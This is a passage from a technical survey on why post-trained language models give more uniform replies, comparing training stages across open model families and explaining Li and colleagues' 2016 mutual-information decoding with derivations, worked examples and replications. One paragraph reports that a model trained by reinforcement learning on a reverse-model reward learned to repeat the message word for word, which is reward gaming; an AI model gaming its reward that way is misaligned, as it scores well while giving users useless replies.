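Springer and colleagues looked only at tuning on example answers, known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but chat assistants go through further stages. If a developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage, researchers can send the same messages to every copy and find the stage at which the replies become alike. The first copy is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. SFT comes next, usually followed by preference training. This can be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model to predict raters' choices, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

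Few developers publish copies of a model from before and during post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that the companies behind closed assistants release only the finished model, so outsiders have no base model to compare it with. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), most releases, including Llama 3, lack the intermediate versions. Recent studies therefore rely heavily on Tülu 3 and OLMo, two open families from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), earlier work on creative writing usually compared a base model with one finished version. That comparison cannot show which stage of post-training caused a difference.

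Even when the model saved after each stage is available, the stages differ in their data as well as their method. If variety drops after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the cause could be imitation in general or the particular examples used. Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, so preference training may reduce variety only a little because SFT has already removed most of it. Base models continue a text instead of answering a request, so researchers have to prompt them differently or leave them out of the comparison.

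### Summaries and instructions in 2023

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured sameness within a message and across messages. They tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used it for reinforcement learning.

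For each of 500 test posts, they drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1. They measured variety within a post by scoring its 16 summaries together, then averaged over the posts. To measure variety across posts, they scored 500 summaries together, one from each post. They used three scores: the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length; the average difference in meaning, measured with embeddings; and how often a classifier judged that two summaries contradicted each other and did not imply each other.

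On the first two scores, the RLHF model's replies to the same message were much less varied than the SFT model's, and its replies to different messages were only slightly less varied. The third score showed no meaningful difference in either case. Models from another family, OPT, showed the same pattern at several sizes.

To see whether the reward model alone explained the drop, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the SFT model for each message and kept the one with the highest reward. Across messages, these summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries on the first two scores, so the small drop across messages came at least partly from reinforcement learning itself. Kirk and colleagues consider their result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes replies to different messages more alike. The effect is mild compared with the repetition in Li and colleagues' 2016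 paper, where the subtitle model gave one of four stock replies to about a third of the test messages.

They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the SFT version and so preserve its variety. Instead, both variety within a message and quality fell. The formula that predicts more variety describes the optimum, which real training may not reach.

On the second task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety between models. They suspected that this was because their scores suit short texts. Replies also grew much longer after preference training. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which supplied the instruction models, the average reply was 278 characters long after SFT and 637 after reinforcement learning (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, probably by mistake).

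The example answers suggest another explanation. The answers used for the instruction models all came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, whereas many different people wrote the Reddit summaries. SFT on one model's answers may already have made the replies alike, leaving little variety for preference training to remove. Kirk and colleagues did not score the base model, so their results don't show whether this happened.

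### One base model, three courses of training

The developers of Olmo 3 put one base model through three different courses of post-training, which allows a closer look at the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks followed.
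- Instruct models answer directly. The developers took the Think model after SFT and tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, with the reasoning removed. They then used DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. There are six, trained on different kinds of task.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, stories and contested questions. They measured variety mainly by the average difference in meaning between replies to the same prompt. The changes below are percentages of the base model's score.

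| Course | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed almost nothing from the Think models, which had little left to lose, and far more from the Instruct models. This fits the explanation suggested above for Kirk and colleagues' instruction models.

Instruct's second round of SFT raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so the −38 is the remaining loss relative to the base model, not a loss during that round. Skobelev and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its training examples.

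Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine the loss of variety. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, since the Think and Instruct data differ in format and subject as well as in the number of sources, and the two rounds of SFT had different starting points. Both courses of training also ended with about a third of the original variety, so the data affected when the variety disappeared much more than how much was left.

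The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning with automatic checks need not make replies alike, but these models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems, while the finished Think model solved 93% and Instruct 80%. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for Think and Instruct.

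Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct replies only. The share of the drop in variety that remained was 83% on requests with strict format rules, 57–64% on maths and less than 10% on one programming test. Less variety among correct answers is still a disadvantage if one wants to sample several attempts. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers to the school maths problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, and the Think model's by 0.4.

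The choice of score matters even more. On story prompts, post-training raised the Think model's score for distinct word sequences from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its score for differences in meaning from 0.54 to 0.20, so the wording became more varied while the stories became more similar. A reader who saw only counts such as distinct-1 and distinct-2 could have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

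Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the sameness, by making the Think models answer directly. Accuracy on checkable tasks fell by 8 to 32 points, but the answers became no more varied, apart from small gains on stories and on the requests with format rules.

### Random numbers and hiding places

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks that require variety. They used the Llama 3.1 base model at two sizes, three Tülu 3 versions built on it (after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe), and Meta's own post-trained version.

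They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models came fairly close to choosing every number equally often. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. By a standard measure of distance from equal frequencies, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times as far off as the base models. SFT alone increased this distance the least.

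Then the models played two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and chose the best immediate counter-move. A player who chooses at random has a net score (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) of 71.4 in hide-and-seek and zero in rock paper scissors.

| Game and number of parameters | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, 8 billion | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
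| Hide-and-seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |
| Rock paper scissors, 8 billion | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |

The largest drops in hide-and-seek came with SFT (52 and 45 points), while the largest in rock paper scissors came with DPO (10 and 13 points). The models and stages were the same in both games, so which stage appears responsible depends on the task.

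The result was different when the larger models were asked for ten numbers in one reply. The full Tülu recipe produced more even frequencies than the base model did, partly because the post-trained models avoided repeating a number, as people do when they try to look random. A truly random list of this kind most often contains three repeats, as did the base model's lists, but the post-trained models' lists most often contained none.

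West and Potts also ran four small poetry contests with human readers. Readers judged the base model's poem the most original in all four, but they preferred it in only one and never rated it the most pleasant.

### What the base model already favours

The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a smaller margin. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this pattern is general, and that SFT reveals and amplifies a sameness already present in the base model.

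They first drew 50 replies to each of the 100 open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models, at two sizes each. After SFT, the average similarity between replies was above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and nearly the same requests had the most uniform replies at the end as after SFT. The sameness therefore came before preference training. However, the test left out the base models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 even between replies with different ideas.

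Fortier and colleagues then ran their own SFT on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still had one clearly most common image for every topic except hope. Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image made up 48–92% of the new replies, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1–12%. The model did not adopt food images at all. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, its most common image for time was still a river, in 48% of replies.

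Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their next experiment weakens this conclusion, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. They consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in the tuning data. But real tuning sets contain millions of examples, so a stock answer could easily occur many times.

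The base models gave varied metaphors when Fortier and colleagues asked them to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of completions, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. On the other topics, the most common metaphor had a lower share, at 16–56%.

This opening imitates a chat assistant, and the training data of recent base models probably includes many assistants' replies from the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Some of the sameness in a recent base model may therefore come from the post-training of older models.

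Parikh made a more direct comparison by putting the 96 prompts of the one-word test to each stage of several open models and calculating the entropy of their answers. For OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, entropy was 3.19 bits for the base model, 1.35 after SFT, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 at the end. This is equivalent to a fall from about nine equally common answers to about two, mostly during SFT. For Tülu 3 8B, entropy fell from 3.92 to 2.93 bits with SFT and then barely changed. The drop during SFT occurs partly because the model learns to answer the question, whereas a base model may continue the prompt with something else.

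To avoid that problem, Parikh also measured the probability each model gave to each answer on a short list of common ones. In 56–68% of categories, the base models already gave the highest probability to the answer most popular among the 105 chat models, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT did not increase that percentage, but in the largest model it raised the popular answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

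"Serendipity" is an exception. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model never gave it when asked to pick a word (0 of 199 answers). It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those, a simulated tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the one it returns most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation, since only retraining without those examples could test whether they caused the change.

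### The same one-sided signal through several methods

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the training themselves, so they could use the same questions and target with different methods. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of the model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

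All three methods shifted the models' default answers towards the trained side. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. The shift extended to questions about work and family, which were not in the training data, and to answers in the models' own words. This makes a model's replies more alike across messages, because it takes the same side whatever the decision is about.

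Not every model received every method, so the experiment doesn't rank the methods. It does show that neither preference training nor SFT is necessary for this kind of sameness. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been through post-training, so the results describe the effect of further tuning.

Dierking and colleagues also told the models to answer from the other side. At first the models did this well, but with more training or a weaker KL penalty, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer anyway. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. In only a small share did the model still recognise the view but refuse to give it. Further tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability to switch sides and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

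All the results above concern what a model says when nobody asks for anything unusual. A model with a narrow default may still give a different answer on request.

### Which stage causes the sameness

The studies seem to disagree about where the loss arises. Kirk and colleagues found it in RLHF, and a study by Liu, cited by Parikh, also places it in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of it arose during SFT in one course of training, but that it was split between SFT and DPO in another. Fortier and colleagues trace it to the base model.

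Differences in the SFT data explain much of this. SFT on varied human text, such as the Reddit summaries, left plenty of variety for preference training to remove. When the data were the answers of one or two models, SFT probably removed most of the variety first. The Tülu and OLMo families are closer to this second case, which would explain why SFT looks so important in recent work.

The choice of measure also explains some of the difference. The earlier study *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of a model's next-word predictions and of its finished outputs. The claim about base models rests largely on which answer ranks first, while the claims about SFT and DPO rest on how often the answers differ. These measures can give different results because a base model can rank "river"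 first and still seldom produce it.

The sharpest apparent conflict is between West and Potts, who found base models' output varied, and Fortier and colleagues, who found it repetitive. The prompts explain the difference. Fortier and colleagues got repetitive metaphors from prompts that imitated an assistant or listed well-known metaphors. With the plain prompt, their base models' metaphors were varied too.

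Most plausibly, the base model mostly determines which answer becomes the most common, and post-training determines how dominant it becomes. In recent open models, SFT usually reduces the variety of answers the most, and preference training reduces it more when SFT has left more. These findings come from a handful of open model families, and nobody outside the companies can check them on the closed assistants that most people use.

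### The 2016 case

Li and colleagues' subtitle model had no post-training. Its single training stage resembled SFT more than the training of a modern base model, because it learned from pairs of messages and replies by maximum likelihood. But its examples came from a huge number of film and television characters rather than from one or two other models.

The 2016 model's stock replies probably came largely from beam search, so sampling would have restored much of the variety. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to replies, so a current assistant can give nearly the same answer every time even when it samples.

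The studies also measure different kinds of sameness. Of the studies here, only Kirk and colleagues compared training stages on how similar a model's replies to unrelated messages were, and they found that RLHF made a small difference. They did not score the base model, so the effect of SFT on the fault reported in 2016 is still unmeasured.

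## The 2016 maximum mutual information objective

To avoid generic replies, Li and colleagues proposed keeping the trained model unchanged and scoring its candidate replies differently. The program looks for a reply that is much more probable after the given message than after messages in general, rather than the most probable reply.

### Deriving the score

Ordinary decoding ranks a reply $T$ to a message $S$ by $\log p(T\mid S)$. Li and colleagues start instead from

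$$\log\frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the message and the reply occur together. The denominator is what that probability would be if the reply had nothing to do with the message. For an unrelated pair the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. Because $p(S,T)=p(S)\,p(T\mid S)$, the score simplifies to

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\log p(T),$$

where $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown. Both logarithms are negative, so subtracting the second one raises every score, but it raises the score of a rare reply more than that of a common one.

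For a single pair, this quantity is the pointwise mutual information. Its average over all pairs is the mutual information, so the method is called maximum mutual information (MMI). Speech recognition researchers had used MMI since the 1980s.

Li and colleagues add a weight, $\lambda$, that sets how heavily to penalise generic replies:

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary decoding, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the full pointwise mutual information.

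Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the same score. It states that

$$\log p(T)=\log p(T\mid S)+\log p(S)-\log p(S\mid T),$$

and substituting this into the weighted score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)-\lambda\log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so dropping it does not change the ranking. The new term, $p(S\mid T)$, is the probability of the message given the reply, which is low for a reply such as "I don't know".

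### A worked example

Suppose that someone asks "What is your name?" and that a model gives three candidate replies these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Given this message | In general |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| My name is John | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| My name is Zebulon | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

The scores, using natural logarithms, depend on $\lambda$:

| Reply | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
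|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | −3.91 | −2.53 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| My name is John | −5.30 | −2.54 | −0.69 | 3.91 |
| My name is Zebulon | −11.51 | −5.99 | −2.30 | 6.91 |

"I don't know" is four times as probable as "My name is John" after this message, but 100 times as probable in general. The two replies tie when

$$\lambda=\frac{\log 4}{\log 100}\approx 0.30,$$

and John wins at any higher value. If "I don't know" were also 100 times as probable after this message, the tie would come at $\lambda=1$. So with $\lambda$ below 1, a specific reply can overtake a generic one only if the message favours it.

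A high $\lambda$ causes the opposite problem. Above about 0.67, Zebulon beats John, although very few people are called Zebulon. In this example the penalty gives a sensible answer only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.30 and 0.67, so researchers have to tune $\lambda$.

The second form of the score gives the same ranking. If one message in 1,000 is "What is your name?", the probability of that message is $0.02\times0.001/0.01$, or 0.002, given the reply "I don't know" and 0.05, which is 25 times as high, given "My name is John". At $\lambda=0.5$ the scores are −5.06 for "I don't know" and −4.15 for "My name is John", and the gap of 0.92 is the same as in the table.

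### Ordinary training, new scoring

Li and colleagues trained their models by ordinary maximum likelihood and used MMI only when choosing replies, although the title of their 2016 paper calls it an objective function. They explain that training sequence-to-sequence models on MMI directly is difficult, and that they wanted to adjust $\lambda$ without training a new model each time.

Each form of the score leads to a different practical method. Because each method involves a compromise, the two methods no longer give the same ranking.

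**MMI-antiLM** uses the first form. It is named after the term $-\lambda\log p(T)$, which acts as an "anti-language model". A language model gives high probability to fluent sentences as well as common phrases, so the term penalises good grammar along with blandness. In theory this should do no harm when $\lambda$ is below 1, because $p(T\mid S)$ should lower an ungrammatical reply's score by more than the anti-language model term raises it. Li and colleagues found, however, that some ungrammatical replies were still selected.

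The example shows how this can happen. A jumble such as "John name my is" should be about equally improbable with and without the message. If both probabilities are $10^{-12}$, its score at $\lambda=0.5$ is −13.8, far below the −0.69 of "My name is John". But if the model mistakenly gives the jumble a probability of $10^{-6}$ after this message, its score rises to 0 and it ranks above that reply.

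To prevent this, Li and colleagues apply the penalty only to the first few words:

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\sum_{i\le k}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $k$ is the number of words that receive the penalty. (Their printed formula multiplies each word's probability by 1 up to the threshold and by 0 after it. Taken literally, this would make the whole product zero for longer replies, so the weight must be meant for the logarithms.) The first words largely determine the rest of a reply, so penalising them does the most for variety. Ungrammatical passages tended to come later, where the message has less influence on the decoder. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sudden cut-off.

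The cut-off also weakens the penalty. Suppose $k=1$, 14% of all replies begin with "I", and 1% begin with "My". "I don't know" and "My name is John" then tie at a $\lambda$ of about 0.53 instead of 0.30. But the jumble no longer wins. If one reply in 1,000 begins with "John", the jumble scores −10.4 at $\lambda=0.5$, against −3.0 for "My name is John".

The program can calculate this score word by word and so use it during the beam search. Li and colleagues limited replies to 20 words and added a separately weighted term for reply length. Google used a similar correction for common replies in Gmail.

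**MMI-bidi** uses the second form and needs models in both directions. Li and colleagues trained a reverse model of the same design on the same pairs, with messages and replies swapped, so that it predicts the message from the reply. It cannot score a reply until the reply is complete, and there are far too many possible replies to complete them all. The program therefore works in two steps:

1. The ordinary model produces an N-best list by beam search, with a beam size of 200.
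2. The reverse model scores each reply on the list, and the program reranks the list by the combined score, including a term for length.

Replies from an ordinary beam search are generally grammatical, so MMI-bidi avoids the main weakness of MMI-antiLM. But reranking with the reverse model can't help if every candidate is a variation on "I don't know". Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend long candidate lists.

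Long lists only partly solve the problem because, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* points out, the candidates from beam search often differ only in punctuation or small changes of form. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) modifies beam search to lower the score of the second-best and later continuations of the same partial reply, so that the beam keeps replies with different beginnings. BLEU was 1.30 with ordinary beam search, 1.88 after reranking its list and 2.21 after reranking the more varied list. On the longer replies, the scores were 0.89, 1.17 and 1.68. The reranking also used the length of the reply and its general probability, so the gains can't be attributed to the reverse model alone.

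*Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) likewise warns that reranking sometimes comes too late to have much effect, and cites evidence that it helps with short sequences but not longer ones.

### The Twitter experiment

Li and colleagues trained their model on 23 million Twitter snippets, tuned it on 2,118 conversations and tested it on 2,114. The model received each message together with the turn before it. For comparison, they reprinted the scores of two earlier systems, trained on about 50 million examples, that treated conversation as translation and built replies from stored phrases.

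| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Phrase-based translation, neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

MMI-bidi's BLEU score was 21% higher than that of the ordinary model with beam search, and its distinct-1 and distinct-2 were more than twice as high. The gain from MMI-antiLM was much smaller, and its distinct-1 was almost the same as that of greedy decoding, which requires no new score. *Teaching Machines to Converse* attributes the greater variety of greedy decoding to search errors, since a less thorough search finds the generic reply less often.

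The BLEU scores probably favour MMI somewhat. The tuning and test conversations were selected partly for how relevant and interesting the human replies were, so few of the reference replies are dull. A model that says "I don't know" as often as people do would lose points on this test.

Li and colleagues then showed crowdsourced judges a random sample of 1,000 test items. Five judges saw each pair of replies, one from MMI-bidi and one from another system, and decided which was better. The judges could declare a tie, and identical replies automatically received the same score. The gain is the average difference in score:

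| MMI-bidi compared with | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Phrase-based translation, neural reranking | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

If a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, a gain of 0.11 means that MMI-bidi won 11 percentage points more often than it lost. All four intervals exclude zero, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. However, the judges had instructions to prefer replies specific to the message and the preceding turn over generic ones. The comparison therefore shows that MMI-bidi's replies were more specific, but it gives little evidence of what people would prefer without this instruction.

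The results for the translation systems show the limits of distinct-1 and distinct-2. Both systems scored about twice as high as MMI-bidi on distinct-1, but judges still clearly preferred MMI-bidi.

In a separate test, seven judges rated each of MMI-bidi's 1,000 replies on a five-point scale. The average was 3.84, and the middle half of the ratings lay between 3.57 and 4.14. The judges did not rate the ordinary model's replies or the human replies on this scale, so the 3.84 has no baseline.

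The judges saw replies like these. When one person wrote "How long does it take you guys to learn the drill?", the ordinary model replied "I don't even know" and MMI-bidi replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is more specific but answers "when" instead of "how long". To "I'm waiting!! I have even got biscuits waiting for you??", MMI-bidi replied "I'll send you a pic when I get home xx", while the ordinary model replied that it had no idea what the person was talking about. Both models gave the same reply to "I am off all week next week".

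### The OpenSubtitles experiment

For the subtitle experiment, Li and colleagues trained on a collection of 60 to 70 million lines and tested on the film-script pairs. Li's dissertation reports the same experiment with very different results:

| System | BLEU, 2016 | Distinct-1, 2016 | Distinct-2, 2016 | BLEU, dissertation | Distinct-1, dissertation | Distinct-2, dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
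| Ordinary model | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 | 7.16 | 0.0420 | 0.133 |
| MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 | 7.60 | 0.0674 | 0.220 |
| MMI-bidi | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 | 8.26 | 0.0758 | 0.288 |

In the 2016 paper, MMI-antiLM's distinct-1 score was more than three times the ordinary model's, while MMI-bidi's was less than twice the ordinary model's. Li and colleagues explained that the ordinary model's N-best lists were so dull on this dataset that MMI-bidi had few interesting replies to choose from when reranking them.

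In the dissertation, MMI-bidi is the best system on all three scores. The dissertation also describes the more varied beam search, which may explain why MMI-bidi overtook MMI-antiLM. That search does not readily explain why the ordinary model's BLEU score rose from 1.28 to 7.16 and its distinct-1 increased more than sevenfold, and the dissertation gives no reason for the change. Both sets of results favour MMI over the ordinary model, but they differ on which version is better and by how much.

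Replies to ten randomly chosen messages show both the benefit and the drawback of MMI-antiLM. To "How come you never say it?", it replied "Because I don't want to hurt you", where the ordinary model replied "I don't know". To "I'm losing my grip", it replied "I'm the only one in the world", which has no clear connection to the message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMI models occasionally produce completely irrelevant replies and that the balance between interest and relevance still needed improvement.

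Li and colleagues report a clear decrease in generic replies, but they do not give the most direct evidence for it. Four stock strings made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies, and the paper has no equivalent count for either MMI version.

### Figures that do not match

Several numbers in the published paper conflict with one another:

- MMI-bidi's BLEU score on Twitter is 5.22 in the table and 5.90 in the text.
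- The subtitle table gives MMI-bidi a BLEU gain of 28.2%, but going from 1.28 to 1.44 is a gain of 12.5%. A score of 1.64 would fit the stated gain, so one digit may be wrong.
- The same table gives MMI-antiLM a distinct-2 gain of 407%, but going from 0.0136 to 0.066 is a gain of 385%. A score of 0.069 would fit.
- The ordinary model's distinct-1 on Twitter is 0.023 in the table and 0.017 in the text.

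The last conflict probably comes from an earlier draft, whose table contains the 0.017. In that draft, the BLEU scores on Twitter were 3.62 for the ordinary model, 3.90 for MMI-antiLM and 4.61 for MMI-bidi. MMI-bidi had a distinct-1 score of 0.024, less than half the published value.

These conflicts do not change the order of the systems in the 2016 tables, but they make the exact size of the gains uncertain, especially since the scores also changed substantially between the draft, the paper and the dissertation.

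### Later tests

Jiang and colleagues tested both versions three years later, as baselines for their own loss function. They trained new models on about 30 million pairs of subtitle lines and 904,000 Twitter conversations, and used a beam size of 200 for MMI and greedy decoding for the ordinary model. They also fine-tuned the ordinary model with further training in smaller batches.

| System | Subtitles: distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU | Twitter: distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
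|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.0270 | 0.0863 | 7.34 | 0.0587 | 0.1773 | 8.77 |
| Ordinary model, fine-tuned | 0.0361 | 0.1416 | 7.61 | 0.0569 | 0.1754 | 8.82 |
| MMI-antiLM | 0.0273 | 0.1068 | 7.83 | 0.0623 | 0.1821 | 6.51 |
| MMI-bidi | 0.0306 | 0.1219 | 7.01 | 0.0542 | 0.1516 | 8.20 |

On subtitles, both MMI versions gave more varied replies than the ordinary model but less varied ones than the fine-tuned model, so a little extra training did more for variety than MMI did. The comparison is not quite even, because the MMI versions apparently used the model without that training. MMI changes only how the model chooses replies, so it would also work on the fine-tuned model, but the paper includes no test of the two together.

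On Twitter, MMI-bidi was worse than the ordinary model on all three scores. MMI-antiLM slightly raised the distinct scores but lowered BLEU from 8.77 to 6.51. Jiang and colleagues suspect that MMI-bidi did poorly because its reverse model had to predict two turns by different people from a single reply. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues also joined the message to the turn before it, and MMI-bidi was their best system on Twitter. Li and colleagues had about 25 times as many Twitter conversations, which may have produced a much better reverse model.

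MMI also did poorly in human comparisons on 1,000 Twitter messages. Three judges per item considered relevance, interest and grammar. They preferred the new loss function to the ordinary model by 38.6% to 21.5%, to MMI-antiLM by 51.3% to 19.4%, and to MMI-bidi by 61.9% to 20.9%. The judges never compared MMI with the ordinary model directly, but the new loss function's much larger margins over both MMI versions suggest that they would have preferred the ordinary model.

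In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) had a similar result with the newer Transformer, the design behind current language models. They used the same conversations for English learners as in their later "I don't know" test and reranked lists of 100 candidates with a reverse model. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.1 gave the best automatic quality scores. In the worked example above, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would leave "I don't know" in first place.

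Even with this mild setting, reranking made the replies slightly worse. Distinct-1 stayed at 0.029, distinct-2 fell from 0.116 to 0.101, and the automatic quality scores also fell a little. Reranking had the same effect on a second model, trained on paraphrases of the human replies. The judges compared the two models with each other, both with reranking, so their judgments don't show whether reranking helped.

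A test on a larger model was more favourable. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 further on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They sampled 16 replies to each message and returned the one from which a reverse model could best predict the message. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1 when ranking the sampled replies.

| Source of replies | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Words per reply |
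|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 4.56 | 0.068 | 0.263 | 12.2 |
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 7.92 | 0.124 | 0.487 | 11.3 |
| 16 samples, reranked | 3.94 | 0.094 | 0.456 | 17.2 |
| People | 7.48 | 0.145 | 0.630 | 13.1 |

Reranking gave much more varied replies than greedy decoding, with a small drop in BLEU. But the candidates came from random sampling, which adds variety on its own, and the table has no row for sampled replies without reranking. Beam search scored even higher than reranking on both distinct measures, the opposite of the 2016 result on Twitter. This may be because Zhang and colleagues removed especially bland replies, about 1% of the total, from the training data.

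They also asked judges to compare replies to 2,000 messages for relevance, informativeness and resemblance to human writing. They were surprised to find that the judges may have preferred the reranked replies to those of real people. They suggested that many of the human replies were erratic or referred to internet jokes the judges didn't know.

The tests differ in too many ways for any single cause to explain why MMI helped in some and not in others. Reranking can work only if the candidate list contains good, specific replies and the reverse model is accurate enough to score them highly. The test that used the most training data and sampled its candidates met these conditions best and had some of the better results.

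### Relevance or diversity?

The reverse model in MMI-bidi measures how easily one can predict the message from the reply. In their paper on the "I don't know" problem, Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that this addresses relevance and not diversity in a broad sense, despite the title of the 2016 paper. In terms of Grice's maxims, the method would target off-topic replies, whereas "I don't know" fails by saying too little.

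The score for a reply does not depend on what the program has said to anyone else. A model could answer "My name is John" to every wording of the question about its name, and the reverse model would rate that reply highly each time. The score also does not reward giving different replies to the same message.

However, across messages, relevance in this sense and diversity are closely connected. The mutual information between messages and replies equals the entropy of the replies minus the entropy that remains once the message is known:

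$$I(S;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid S).$$

Beam search always gives the same reply to the same message, so the entropy of the reply given the message is zero. The mutual information between the messages a program receives and its replies therefore equals the entropy of the replies. For example, if a program receives four equally common messages, the mutual information is 0 bits if it answers "I don't know" to all of them and 2 bits if it gives each a different reply.

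This only partly answers the objection, because the MMI score uses probabilities learned from human conversations, not from the program's own output. Choosing the highest-scoring reply to each message separately doesn't necessarily produce the most varied set of replies. But Li and colleagues described programs giving the same reply to many different messages, and rewarding a close link between reply and message is a reasonable remedy for that.

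A more serious problem is that a reply can be closely linked to its message and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tried to train DialoGPT by reinforcement learning with the reverse model's probability as the reward. The model learned to repeat the message word for word. Repetition makes the message perfectly predictable from the reply, and the replies differ from one message to the next, so they do well on these scores' measures of both relevance and diversity. Reranking guards against this to some extent because the ordinary model proposes the candidates. Li and colleagues' score also helps when $\lambda$ is below 1, because it still includes the ordinary probability $p(T\mid S)$.

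### The same subtraction in current language models

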